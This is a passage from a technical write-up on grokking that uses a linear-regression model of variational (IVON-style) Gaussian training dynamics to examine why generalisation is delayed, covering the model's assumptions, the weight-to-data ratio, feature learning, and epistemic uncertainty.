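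The lemma does not cover Gaussians that start too wide in some directions and too narrow in others. If the starting variance is the same in every direction, as it usually is with IVON, the fast directions narrow first and the slow ones widen later. For example, if two directions have rates of 2 and 0.02 and both start with a variance of 2, their total variance falls from 4 to about 3.5 within the first third of a time unit, then rises to 50.5. An equal starting variance can therefore produce a dip but never a peak, which requires the fast directions to start too narrow and the slow ones too wide.

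The linear model therefore does not explain the peak in the transformer's epistemic uncertainty. The mechanism from the section on finished networks fits better. It requires a classifier that starts by giving all answers similar probabilities, so it cannot occur in a regression with fixed noise.

### The other assumptions

**Matched solution.** The derivation assumes that the final mean equals the true weights and fits the training labels exactly. A finite prior prevents this by pulling the weights towards zero. With r = 0.81, 1/τ² = 0.01 and noise-free labels, the final mean has only half the true value along the slowest direction, the one responsible for the delay. With r = 0.25, it has at least 96% of the true value in every direction. When the assumption fails, the losses can contain extra terms that shrink at half the rate and eventually dominate, so the delay formula no longer follows.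 Levi and colleagues point out that label noise also sets a minimum test loss, so a model can never reach high accuracy if the tolerance is too small.

The model's inputs have the same variance in every direction, so all the differences between directions come from having a finite sample. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, and test inputs can have a different distribution from the training inputs. Amir proves that a single training run can generalise on one distribution of test inputs and fail on another. So in general, we can't determine from the training dynamics alone whether or when a model generalises.

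If the model has more weights than examples (r above 1), some directions have an eigenvalue of zero, and training on the data never corrects errors along them. In Levi and colleagues' model without weight decay, a fraction 1 − 1/r of the initial test loss therefore never goes away, which is half at r = 2. By a simple count, the transformer trained on 256 rules and 80% of the inputs has about 110 weights for each combination of a training rule and an input pair. Weight decay changes what happens when r is above 1. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) studies this case in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay.

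**One kind of training dynamics.** The delay exists because some directions converge more slowly than others, and these differences in speed depend on the optimiser. *Sampling via Gradient Flows in the Space of Probability Measures* (2023) compares the Wasserstein flow used here with a natural-gradient flow. For a Gaussian posterior, the widest direction limits how fast the Wasserstein flow converges, while the natural-gradient flow approaches the posterior at the rate e^(−t) in every direction. Under the natural-gradient flow, the mean's training error would still settle before its test error, but at r = 0.81 the delay would be only about 1.5 of that flow's time units.

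IVON uses natural gradients but keeps only one variance per weight. In this model every weight has nearly the same curvature, because every input coordinate has a variance of 1. The slow directions are combinations of many weights, and IVON can't speed them up by rescaling individual weights. There should therefore still be a delay under IVON, although IVON's Gaussian would not follow the equations above.

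The linear model does not learn features. Its matrix A stays constant because the inputs are fixed, whereas the transformer has to build features that extract a rule from its prompt. Gning and Dohmatob's solvable model includes a small part of that process. It has one core feature, which determines the label exactly but has a small amplitude, and many other features that are pure noise. The model fits the training data quickly using the noise features and learns the core feature slowly, because the small amplitude slows the growth of that feature's coefficient.

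The length of the plateau in their model is inversely proportional to the core feature's amplitude, so making the amplitude ten times smaller makes the plateau ten times longer, even if r and the noise features stay the same. The delay formula above has no term for this amplitude. When r is close to 1, the two causes combine, and the noise features can keep test accuracy below its target even when the core coefficient is nearly correct. A long plateau is therefore not enough to tell which process caused it.

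### What the model still explains

In the linear model, unequal learning speeds are enough to delay generalisation, even when every part of the solution improves smoothly from the first step, so a model does not have to discover anything late in training for generalisation to come late. The ratio of weights to data, r, has a strong effect because, as r approaches 1, the slowest directions become slower and their errors become harder to see in the training loss.

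The linear model also has a limited connection to weight uncertainty. Along each direction, the gap in the variance and the squared error of the mean shrink at the same rate. If the Gaussian starts too wide, the model therefore predicts that epistemic uncertainty falls gradually during generalisation. Test loss falls too, and the same slow directions control the last part of both declines.

That fall would be exactly the same with random labels, when there is no rule to learn. The transformer differs because its curvature depends on its predictions and therefore on the labels. A control experiment could measure how much this difference matters by replacing each arithmetic rule with a fixed random table of answers, which the network can memorise but can't extend to unseen inputs. If epistemic uncertainty on those inputs collapsed anyway, the collapse would not be a reliable sign of generalisation.
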